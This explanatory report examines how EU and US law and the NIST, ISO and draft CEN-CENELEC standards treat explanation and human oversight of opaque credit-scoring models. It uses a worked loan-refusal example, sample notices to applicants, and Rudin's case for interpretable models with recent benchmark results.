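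For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could say, for example, that the applicant would have got the loan without two late payments. A bank using an opaque model can easily work this out by removing the late payments from the file and running the model again, without anyone tracing its decision trees. But many changes might have reversed the refusal, and the bank chooses which ones to mention. An applicant who hears about the late payments may never learn that a different postcode would also have been enough.

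The words "actually applied" set a stricter requirement, which a plausible list of reasons does not meet if those reasons did not produce the score. If the Austrian court established that the assessment behind CK's refusal differed from the "equally weighted" result she had received, the agency would have to explain the difference. But the CJEU did not entitle every applicant to everything on the expert's list. An applicant can check whether the bank has the right income or address on file, but may be unable to check whether its explanation matches the model.

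An authority or court may be able to check this, partly because of a CJEU ruling on trade secrets. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal secrets, or other people's data, must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out blanket exclusions such as Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The vendor of the credit model can still keep its decision trees from competitors, but it cannot avoid this review by calling them secret.

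If a vendor supplies only what the lenient reading of "interpret" in the AI Act requires, the bank would be unable to give an applicant the explanation that the GDPR may require. The bank's contract should therefore require the vendor to supply a way of tracing results to their causes, or at least access to the model for testing changes.

### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some applicants whom the GDPR right does not. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them about as seriously, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The applicant can then ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of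 the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives a right to an explanation, can apply even when a decision is not solely automated. If a loan officer actually weighs each application and often departs from the score, a refusal may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR but still within Article 86. The bank might dispute this if the score played only a small part, since recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, though the article itself does not. Article 86 gives no right to human review, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so it fills gaps in the GDPR.

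The Act does not define the "main elements of the decision". The phrase refers to the bank's decision, so it should cover things outside the model, such as the bank's cut-off, the size of the loan and anything the officer noticed in the application. It is less clear whether it also covers the reasons for the score. If the score decided the case, an explanation that gave only a score of 0.12 against a cut-off of 0.08 would hardly be "meaningful", because the applicant would still not know what to contest. The Act is probably best read as requiring the bank to say more about the score the more it relied on it.

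It is unclear when Article 86 begins to apply. The Digital Omnibus kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 and postponed only certain obligations and categories of system, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The postponement in the Commission's proposal concerned Chapter III, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in Chapter III, so a bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027.

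Which start date is right may make little difference to the applicant, because the Article 111 exemption for systems already in use seems to cover Article 86 too. Even when Article 86 applies, enforcement may be weak. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke does not include it among the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, although member states can set other penalties.

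### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US law is narrower but in some ways stricter. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons, whether a person, a scorecard or an opaque model made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) sets out the details from Regulation B, which implements the Act, and its official commentary.

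Under US law, the lender must give the principal reasons for its decision, and they must be factors it actually considered or scored. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or tick the nearest item on a standard form if that was not the real reason. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "age of automobile" can be a complete answer. US law requires less here than the CJEU, which also requires an account of the procedure.

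The circular applied these rules to opaque models. It stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms that prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A footnote warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which may be impossible for some models.

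The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. In the withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025), it did not dispute the content of any of them. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal was not necessarily final. Liput reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" to the same effect in May 2026, but its number and content are so close to those of the 2022 circular that this may be a mix-up.

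The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the circular. The bureau amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, most notably by removing the test under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its effects. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which affects the duty to give reasons. A lender could now contest the circular's warnings about opaque models more easily, but the circular's main conclusion follows almost directly from the rule. If every refused applicant is entitled to accurate reasons, a lender that cannot produce them breaks the law whatever model it uses.

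A separate US rule requires a lender to name the company that supplied a consumer report if the report contributed to the refusal, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. The applicant can then check the report for mistakes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not give the applicant a right to have a person reconsider the decision. Some states go further, including Colorado, which has adopted rules on when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

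### Two notices to the applicant

Suppose the bank refuses applicants whose estimated chance of default is above 8 in 100. This notice, with invented details, would probably satisfy the European rules and most of the American ones:

> We have refused your application for a loan of €8,000. A computer model estimated your chance of default within a year at 12 in 100, and our limit is 8 in 100. A loan officer read your application and found no reason to make an exception. The model used the data on the attached list, which came from your application and from the credit bureau named there. Two late card payments, in March and May, raised your estimate the most, followed by your move four months ago. Without the late payments, your estimate would have been 7 in 100 and we would have offered you the loan. If you had not moved, it would have been 10 in 100 and we would still have refused. If any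 of this is wrong, or if there is something we should take into account, you can reply to this letter. A different loan officer, who can reverse the decision, will look at your case. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

The notice identifies the data, describes the model's role and gives specific reasons. It also explains what would have changed the result and how to contest it. An applicant who made the March payment on time knows what to dispute. A US lender would have to add standard wording, including a statement about the law against credit discrimination.

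This second notice would probably fail:

> Unfortunately, your application did not reach the score we require. Our advanced algorithm weighs several hundred factors, which are confidential. Because the process is fully automated, we cannot comment on individual results or reconsider them.

Regulation B expressly rejects the first sentence as a reason. The second uses complexity and secrecy as grounds for saying nothing, which the CJEU does not allow. The third states that the decision was automated but denies the applicant the human intervention that Article 22 requires in that case.

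The first notice is lawful only if it is true. The bank can confirm the figure of 7 in 100 by running the model again without the late payments. It is harder to verify that the late payments raised the estimate "the most", because the inputs interact across hundreds of trees, and different methods of dividing the score among the inputs can rank them differently.

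## What the NIST and ISO texts and the draft European standards ask for

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act describes how the bank should check its explanations against the model. Engineers usually look for such details in technical standards and guidance. NIST and ISO have published extensive material on explanation and oversight, but following it is voluntary. European standards written for the AI Act will carry more legal weight, but most are still drafts.

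### NIST's "what", "how" and "why"

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) distinguishes between transparency, explainability and interpretability, which people often confuse. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system reached a decision, and interpretability can show why it reached that decision and what the result means to the user.

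For the refused applicant, the answer to "what happened" might be that version 3 of the model used the form and the credit bureau's data to score the application at 0.12 on 4 May. The answer to "how" might be that the model added up one number from each of its 500 trees, and the two late payments raised the total the most. The answer to "why" might be that borrowers in the vendor's data who had recently paid late defaulted more often, so this applicant's score was above the bank's limit.

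The framework's "how" and "why" questions overlap, and its definitions don't quite match them. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the output in the context of the system's purpose. This definition of interpretability fits the lenient reading of "interpret" in the AI Act, but the question "why" fits the strict one, so a vendor can't settle the dispute between the two readings by citing NIST.

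The framework sorts its recommendations under four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Four items deal most directly with oversight and explanation:

- GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for oversight and for the ways people and AI work together.
- MAP 3.5 calls for human oversight processes that the organisation has "defined, assessed, and documented".
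- MEASURE 2.8 calls on the organisation to examine and document risks to transparency and accountability.
- MEASURE 2.9 calls for a model that is "explained, validated, and documented", with its output "interpreted within its context".

The bank could satisfy the first three with well-kept paperwork. None of them states what an overseer must be able to do, so a policy could define the loan officer's role without giving the officer any power to depart from the score. MANAGE 2.4 comes closer by calling for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. This would let the bank's risk team switch off a faulty model, but it does little to help an officer who thinks that one score is wrong.

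MEASURE 2.9 refers to explaining the model, whereas Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act refer to interpreting the output. Taken literally, the voluntary American text is more demanding than the binding European one. But a "representation" of a model's mechanisms can be simplified, and NIST's playbook for the framework accepts post-hoc explanations. The playbook also suggests using inherently explainable models, such as decision trees and rule-based models, where available.

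Under the framework, opacity is a risk to manage and does not disqualify a model. According to the framework, inscrutable systems make risks harder to measure, and each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. A bank could record that nobody can understand its credit model, list what it does to compensate, and still claim to follow the framework.

Following NIST's AI framework can have legal benefits. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects some companies that discover their own violations through internal review, if they substantially comply with NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. A profile adapts a framework to a particular use or technology. In December 2025 NIST issued a preliminary draft of a profile on AI and cybersecurity, but that profile builds on its separate cybersecurity framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of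 July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI framework, which would not affect the items on oversight and explanation.

### Four tests for an explanation

NIST's more detailed treatment of explanation is *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues that is also known as NIST IR 8312. It sets out four principles:

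- **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful.** The intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

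The first principle requires little, because reasons can satisfy it without being correct or clear. A letter citing an "insufficient credit profile" meets it, but fails the second principle if the applicant cannot tell what was insufficient, and the third if the model's decision depended on something else.

The second and third principles often conflict. A printout of all 500 trees would be accurate but useless to the applicant, while "two late payments" is easy to understand but leaves out nearly everything the model did. Phillips and colleagues accept that different people need different explanations, so the bank could send the applicant the short version and its auditors a longer one, as long as neither is false.

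Explanation accuracy is close to what researchers on post-hoc methods call fidelity. It is separate from decision accuracy, since a model can correctly predict a default while the explanation names the wrong cause. An auditor who found the bank's scores excellent would still have to test its explanations. Phillips and colleagues also compare machines with people and find that people's explanations of their own judgments are often unreliable, so a loan officer who refused the applicant without any model might give a sincere but mistaken reason. This is a good argument against demanding perfect explanations from the model, but it does not excuse the bank for sending an explanation it knows to be false.

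The fourth principle covers cases in which a system should give no answer. Phillips and colleagues use the example of a system that identifies birds, which reaches its limits when shown an apple or a photo of a bird too blurred for a confident answer. The credit model is a set of decision trees, and by default it returns a score for any complete application, even one from a kind of borrower who never appeared in the training data. The vendor can add a check that flags unusual applicants, even if the model stays just as opaque. That flag may be more useful than a list of influential inputs to a loan officer deciding when to distrust a score.

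### ISO's definitions

ISO publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two bodies' AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines a system as transparent when appropriate information about it is available to relevant stakeholders. This can include its design choices, data sources, performance and limitations. An organisation is transparent if it communicates its relevant activities and decisions in an understandable way, but neither definition requires anyone to be able to follow how a system computes its outputs.

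ISO defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. A note to the definition adds that this should answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the result was the best one. NIST, however, uses "why" for interpretability and "how" for explainability. If a vendor promises a bank an "explainable" model, the contract should specify whose definition applies or, better, list what the vendor will deliver.

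ISO's closest term to human oversight is controllability, which means that a human "or another external agent" can intervene in the system's functioning. A second program that shuts down the credit model when refusals rise sharply would make the model controllable in this sense. That program alone would not satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires oversight by people.

### What an ISO certificate covers

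Companies can get certified to ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a standard for AI management systems, which are a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for dealing with AI. The standard requires the company to assess its AI risks, consider how its AI systems affect people, check its own performance and correct what goes wrong.

An annex lists 38 controls, or measures for dealing with those risks, and several resemble duties in the AI Act. Under these, the company determines what information users need and provides it. It decides at which stages to keep event logs, which must at least cover the time when the system is in use. It also defines processes for using AI responsibly, and the accompanying guidance mentions human reviewers with authority to override the system. A company may omit a control if it justifies doing so in a statement of applicability.

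In each case the standard requires the organisation to act but sets no threshold for the model. It does not specify how accurate an explanation must be or how often a reviewer should catch a bad score. Two vendors that had both documented their choices properly could therefore hold the same certificate, even though one sells a readable scorecard and the other sells a model made of 500 decision trees with no explanation tool.

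ISO writes the standard, and independent certification bodies issue the certificates. Since 2025 these bodies have had an AI-specific standard to follow, ISO/IEC 42006. Their auditors examine a sample of records and interview staff, normally every year of a three-year cycle. A certificate gives the bank some evidence that the vendor has a working process within its stated scope, which may cover only one product or office. The bank would still need test results for the particular model, and a certificate would not prove to a regulator that the vendor complies with Articles 13 and 14.

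Two other ISO/IEC documents, both technical reports, give advice rather than requirements, so an auditor cannot certify compliance with them. TR 24028 (2020) describes reliable ways for an operator to take over from an AI system. It also points out that someone must first decide which controls to give the vendor, the user or a regulator. In the bank's case, the officer might control single decisions, the risk team might control the model as a whole, and the vendor might control its updates. TR 24368 (2022), an overview of ethical and social concerns, includes human control of technology among its themes.

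The technical specification TS 6254 (2025) lists ways of explaining machine learning models and matches them to the purposes of different groups. It leaves the choice of method to the organisation.

ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy, or organised list, of the information that people may need about an AI system. It describes what each piece of information means and which stakeholders it could help, so the bank could use it as a checklist when it asks the vendor for documents. The standard reached its final draft in 2025, according to the *Information technology* (2025) listing from DIN, the German standards institute. ISO/IEC 42105, which covers human oversight, was at an earlier stage and will still only be guidance when finished. A draft came out in November 2025, and DIN's *Information technology* (2025) entry for it gives 16 February 2026 as the deadline for comments.

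### Why European standards matter more

A high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. The presumption begins only when the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal. Publication by the standards bodies is not enough, and neither is conformity to an ISO standard that the EU has not cited there.

The vendor does not have to use harmonised standards. It can show in some other way that the bank's staff can interpret and oversee the model, but then it has to base its argument on vaguely worded articles. Most vendors will probably find it safer to follow the standard. So if the standard defines what "interpret" involves, that definition may settle the question for most credit models long before a court rules on it.

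According to the European Commission's request for the standards, the presumption applies only to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which concern the system. The bank could not use it to show that its officers have enough training or authority under Article 26, or that its letters to applicants satisfy the GDPR.

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. In October 2025 they decided to speed up the work by having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts and by letting a standard skip the final vote if the public consultation, called an enquiry, went well. They aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026.

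If a standard skips the vote, the committee will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. Suppose a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a draft lets vendors count a bare percentage as help with interpretation. The first edition could still contain that weakness, and if the Commission cited that edition, vendors could rely on it until the next version. The Commission can, however, refuse to cite a deficient standard.

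### One draft becomes several

The draft standard most relevant to the bank's model is prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework". Its Part 1 used to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together, as the Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), shows. AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, still singled out that version as a reference in its December 2025 oversight guide.

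The committee then divided it. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By the summer, Part 3 covered only oversight and Part 1 only logging. Transparency now has its own draft, prEN 18229-2, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standards experts. An earlier Part 2 dealt with accuracy and robustness, so what "Part 2" refers to depends on the date of the source.

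Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, sets requirements for deciding which events a system must log. These include events that help people analyse hazardous situations, may indicate a substantial modification, or help the deployer monitor the system. For the credit model, they might include an update to the trees, a sudden rise in refusals or an application with missing data.

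The draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging that was nearly finished. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes a division of labour in which the international committee does the technical groundwork. The European standard then adapts that work to the law and maps it to the Act's requirements, which makes a presumption of compliance possible.

The draft of Part 3 came out in Germany on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) sets out the draft's structure, which is considerably more detailed than Article 14. The draft starts from risk scenarios and the time available to react. The loan officer can spend an hour on an application, whereas a person supervising software that balances an electricity grid may have less than a second. The draft has a separate clause for systems in which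 people cannot technically intervene in real time, and another for overseers who face overload or conflict.

The draft then divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. The bank might have a senior officer re-examine a sample of refusals each month, have the software flag applicants unlike those in the training data, and have the risk team watch the refusal rate. The draft also covers when a vendor may leave measures to the bank and how much remaining risk these measures can address. Otherwise, a vendor might sell an unsafe model and write in the instructions that the bank should supervise it carefully.

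Like Article 14, the draft covers awareness of automation bias, but it also has a clause on testing for it. This could change what vendors do, since a test needs people, realistic cases and some wrong scores, which takes more work than writing an on-screen warning. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that compliance checks will range from simple checklists to experiments of this kind.

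The draft also sets functional requirements for four kinds of intervention: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state. At the bank, the officer disregards a score by deciding from the application alone, overrides it by approving the loan despite a refusal on the screen, and reverses it by reopening a refusal that has already gone out. A safe state might be a return to the old scorecard, so that the bank can keep lending while the model is off.

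Part 3 has clauses on support for interpreting outputs and on training material for people assigned to oversight. Like Article 14, it refers to interpreting outputs, not models, which gives the lenient reading some further support. But Part 2, on transparency, seems more likely to determine what information the vendor must supply, and therefore whether an officer gets reasons for a score or only its meaning and error rate.

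### Who writes the rules

Private standards bodies write these documents, although their choices can affect people's legal rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors business lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' affiliations and publish the committee's minutes and working documents.

The group had also looked at national committees that work on AI standards. Euronews (2025) reports that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of the French members, 50% of the British and 58% of the Dutch. This suggests that firms selling AI systems have plenty of opportunity to argue for requirements they can easily meet. However, the figures do not show who dominates the European committee, and companies employ many of the people who understand the technology.

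The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it checks finished standards against the law before citing them, and that seven of its officials were registered as observers with the committee. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But the Commission said it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. It had earlier told the group that the department in charge had no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

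The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards. It still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested how. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request, which the Commission is free to decline.

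The EU's Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. European Ombudsman Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court has not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. DIN sells the draft of Part 3 from €105.20. Article 14 is free to read, but an applicant must pay to see how the committee proposes to put it into practice, and cannot find out who argued for a weaker version.

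### The three sets of texts compared

| | NIST | ISO/IEC | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Voluntary, though some laws reward companies that follow it | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it; companies can get certified to 42001 | The AI Act is binding, with high-risk duties for credit scoring from December 2027; harmonised standards are voluntary but create a presumption of compliance |
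| Addressee | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | Under 42001, any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI | Mainly the provider under Articles 13 and 14; the deployer under Articles 26 and 86 |
| What to explain | The model, and its output in context | Whatever information the organisation determines that users need | Enough for the deployer to interpret the output; for some affected persons, the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
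| What overseers must be able to do | Carry out the roles the organisation defines; someone should be able to deactivate a failing system | Carry out the organisation's own processes for responsible use | Understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system |
| Is an opaque model ruled out? | No, though the playbook suggests explainable models where available | No | Not expressly, but a strict reading of "interpret" could exclude some models |

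## The view that only interpretable models can comply in high-stakes uses

On the strict reading of the AI Act, the loan officer has to know why this applicant scored 0.12 rather than 0.03. Some researchers think the officer can know this only if the model is one that people can read. The best-known argument for this view is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

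Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that an explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation always matched the original, the bank could use it instead. Any explanation that the bank needs alongside its model must therefore sometimes differ from the model, and it is wrong in those cases. The officer cannot tell which cases those are. An imitation that matches the model for 90% of applicants misdescribes it for the other 10%, and this applicant could be one of them.

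An imitation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Because the simple model used race, ProPublica claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that COMPAS might use only things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. An imitation of the credit model could similarly attribute a decision to the applicant's postcode when the model doesn't use postcodes. A bank that gave the applicant this explanation would fail to describe the procedure "actually applied", which the EU's Court of Justice requires.

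This argument does not apply to every statement a bank might make about an opaque model. The bank might say, for instance, that the estimate would have been 7 in 100 without the late payments, which does not rely on an imitation. Rudin considers such statements insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because they don't help an officer who knows something the model doesn't take into account.

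Rudin wrote before the AI Act existed and did not claim that opaque models were illegal. Rudin read the GDPR as requiring only an explanation, and perhaps not even an accurate one. The view that opaque models cannot comply therefore also depends on the strict reading of Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, under which the officer must know the reasons for a score. Rudin supplies the other premise, that an explanation which may be wrong does not give the officer that knowledge.

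### Scoring one applicant by hand

Suppose the vendor replaces its 500 trees with this invented scorecard, on which more points mean more risk.

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the past 12 months | None 0, one 1, two or more 3 |
| Time at current address | A year or more 0, less 1 |
| Loan repayments as a share of income | Up to 30% 0, more 2 |
| Length of credit history | Three years or more 0, less 2 |
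| Credit applications in the past six months | Up to two 0, three or more 2 |

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected defaults per 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 23 |

The applicant paid late in March and May (3 points), moved four months ago (1 point) and spends 35% of income on loan repayments (2 points). The total is 6 points, which corresponds to 12 defaults per 100 applicants. The bank refuses the application because its limit is 8 defaults per 100.

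The officer can trace the result by adding three numbers and can check each answer against a document, without calling the vendor. If a bank statement shows that the March payment arrived on time, the applicant has one late payment, the total falls to 4 and the bank grants the loan.

The applicant can also contest the result when every answer is correct. For example, the applicant may have moved for a better-paid job that starts next week. The scorecard has no question about future income, so the officer knows that the score does not already reflect the new job, and can see that a lower repayment share would remove 2 points. If the model had several hundred inputs, the officer couldn't tell whether some of them already reflected the new job. Judges had this problem with COMPAS, which does not take into account how serious the current charge is. They were supposed to weigh that themselves,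 and Rudin suspected that many did not know it was missing.

A short scorecard also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. Rudin points out that if 1% of answers contain a typing error, more than half of completed surveys contain at least one. At the same error rate, only about 5% of five-question scorecards would contain one.

### What readability costs in accuracy

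A bank would not accept these arguments if the scorecard predicted defaults much worse than an opaque model. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin finds that simple models often do about as well as boosted trees or neural networks on tabular data, which has meaningful entries in rows and columns, as in a loan file.

The most famous example is again COMPAS. The CORELS algorithm produced three rules that predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false predictions. But experts designed COMPAS. It is not a complex machine learning model, and Rudin notes that people could interpret it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that the courts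 gained no accuracy by using a secret model, but it doesn't show whether a more complex one would be more accurate.

Credit scoring is a better test of complexity. In 2001 Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, reported that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights, as Rudin (2025) recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. In 2018 FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the contest's data.

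Other researchers did find that interpretable models were less accurate. They usually measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect model scores 1.00. In a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues found that ensembles, which combine many models, raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026).

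Recent results are also mixed. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that, on data from the lender Lending Club, a readable model with a few inputs performed comparably to a black box that used every input. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which replies to Rudin, the black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and the readable model 0.900. Given one positive and one negative case, the black box would rank the pair wrongly about 8 times in 100, and the readable model about 10 times.

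The TabArena benchmark gives a broader comparison. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues launched it in *TabArena* (2025), keeping 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined, and they still update it. TabArena uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so a model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 10 datasets out of 11. The table shows results from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) on the 38 classification datasets, since predicting default is a classification task.

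| Model | Can a person follow it? | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error is, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes, if short | 1,070 | 32% |
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | Yes, if it has few inputs | 1,302 | 22% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1,400 | 19% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (tabular foundation model) | No | 1,845 | 9% |

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns a curve for each input that shows how much each value raises or lowers the prediction, then adds up these effects. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on a huge number of mostly artificial tables. For a loan decision, it takes the bank's past loans and the new application as input and predicts the outcome without further training.

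Boosted trees should beat the EBM on about 64% of datasets, but judging by the last column, their error is only about 4% lower. TabPFN-3.5 should beat the EBM on about 96% of datasets, with an error roughly 14% lower. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.80, boosted trees would reach about 0.81 and TabPFN-3.5 about 0.83. The EBM and CatBoost figures are for combinations of several tuned models. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read, is rated 1,268.

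The gap may be smaller for a bank. TabArena splits its data at random, whereas a bank learns from past loans and scores future applicants. Cheng and colleagues report that TabPFN-3.5's lead over CatBoost in classification falls from 445 points to 208 on BeyondArena, a newer benchmark that includes some splits by time. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. Foundation models did best on average, but their advantage was largest where data were scarce or defaults rare, so a bank with many past loans would probably gain less from them.

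Rudin's premise therefore still roughly holds in comparisons with boosted trees like the bank's, but looks doubtful in comparisons with the newest foundation models. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many problems with unpredictable outcomes because they can't, but the 2026 ratings are hard to reconcile with that claim.

Rudin would object that benchmarks hold the data fixed. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Reading the models let the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes helped much more than switching algorithms. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that TabArena leaves out work on the inputs, and that such work could change the ranking. But a vendor could use a readable model to clean the data and then train an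 opaque one on the result.

### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that a good readable model exists. Whether people default depends partly on events that no loan file predicts, such as illness or redundancy, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and many quite different models are about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Hoadley observed it at Fair Isaac, where every model with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on test data.

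Rudin, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr turned this into a mathematical argument in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within, say, one percentage point of the most accurate model available. They assume that every complex model has a simple one close to it, which makes nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a complex model and its neighbourhood, meaning every model close to it, then it must also contain a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains that the more of these neighbourhoods fit into the set without overlapping, the more simple models it contains.

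The assumption is plausible for loan files. But the argument shows only that a simple model exists, and finding it can be hard. Older methods build a decision tree one question at a time and may use 200 conditions where 5 would do. CORELS instead searches for the rule list with the lowest value of

training error + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place.

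Before searching for a simple model, a vendor can make a rough check by running several very different algorithms on the same data, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a simple model may do as well. If a foundation model clearly beats the rest, there is less reason to expect a simple model to match it.

The same argument also raises a problem for the scorecard, because equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. An applicant whom this scorecard refuses might pass another that predicts just as well. The applicant can see which criteria the bank chose, but that doesn't make the choice less arbitrary.

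### Images, long scorecards and the law

The theory gives little reason to expect simple models to compete on images, speech or language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so such data has little of the noise that makes simple models competitive, and Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language. Rudin's colleagues have built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as a typical sparrow's head, and these are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But although a person can see which parts the network matched, nobody can follow how it calculates their similarity.

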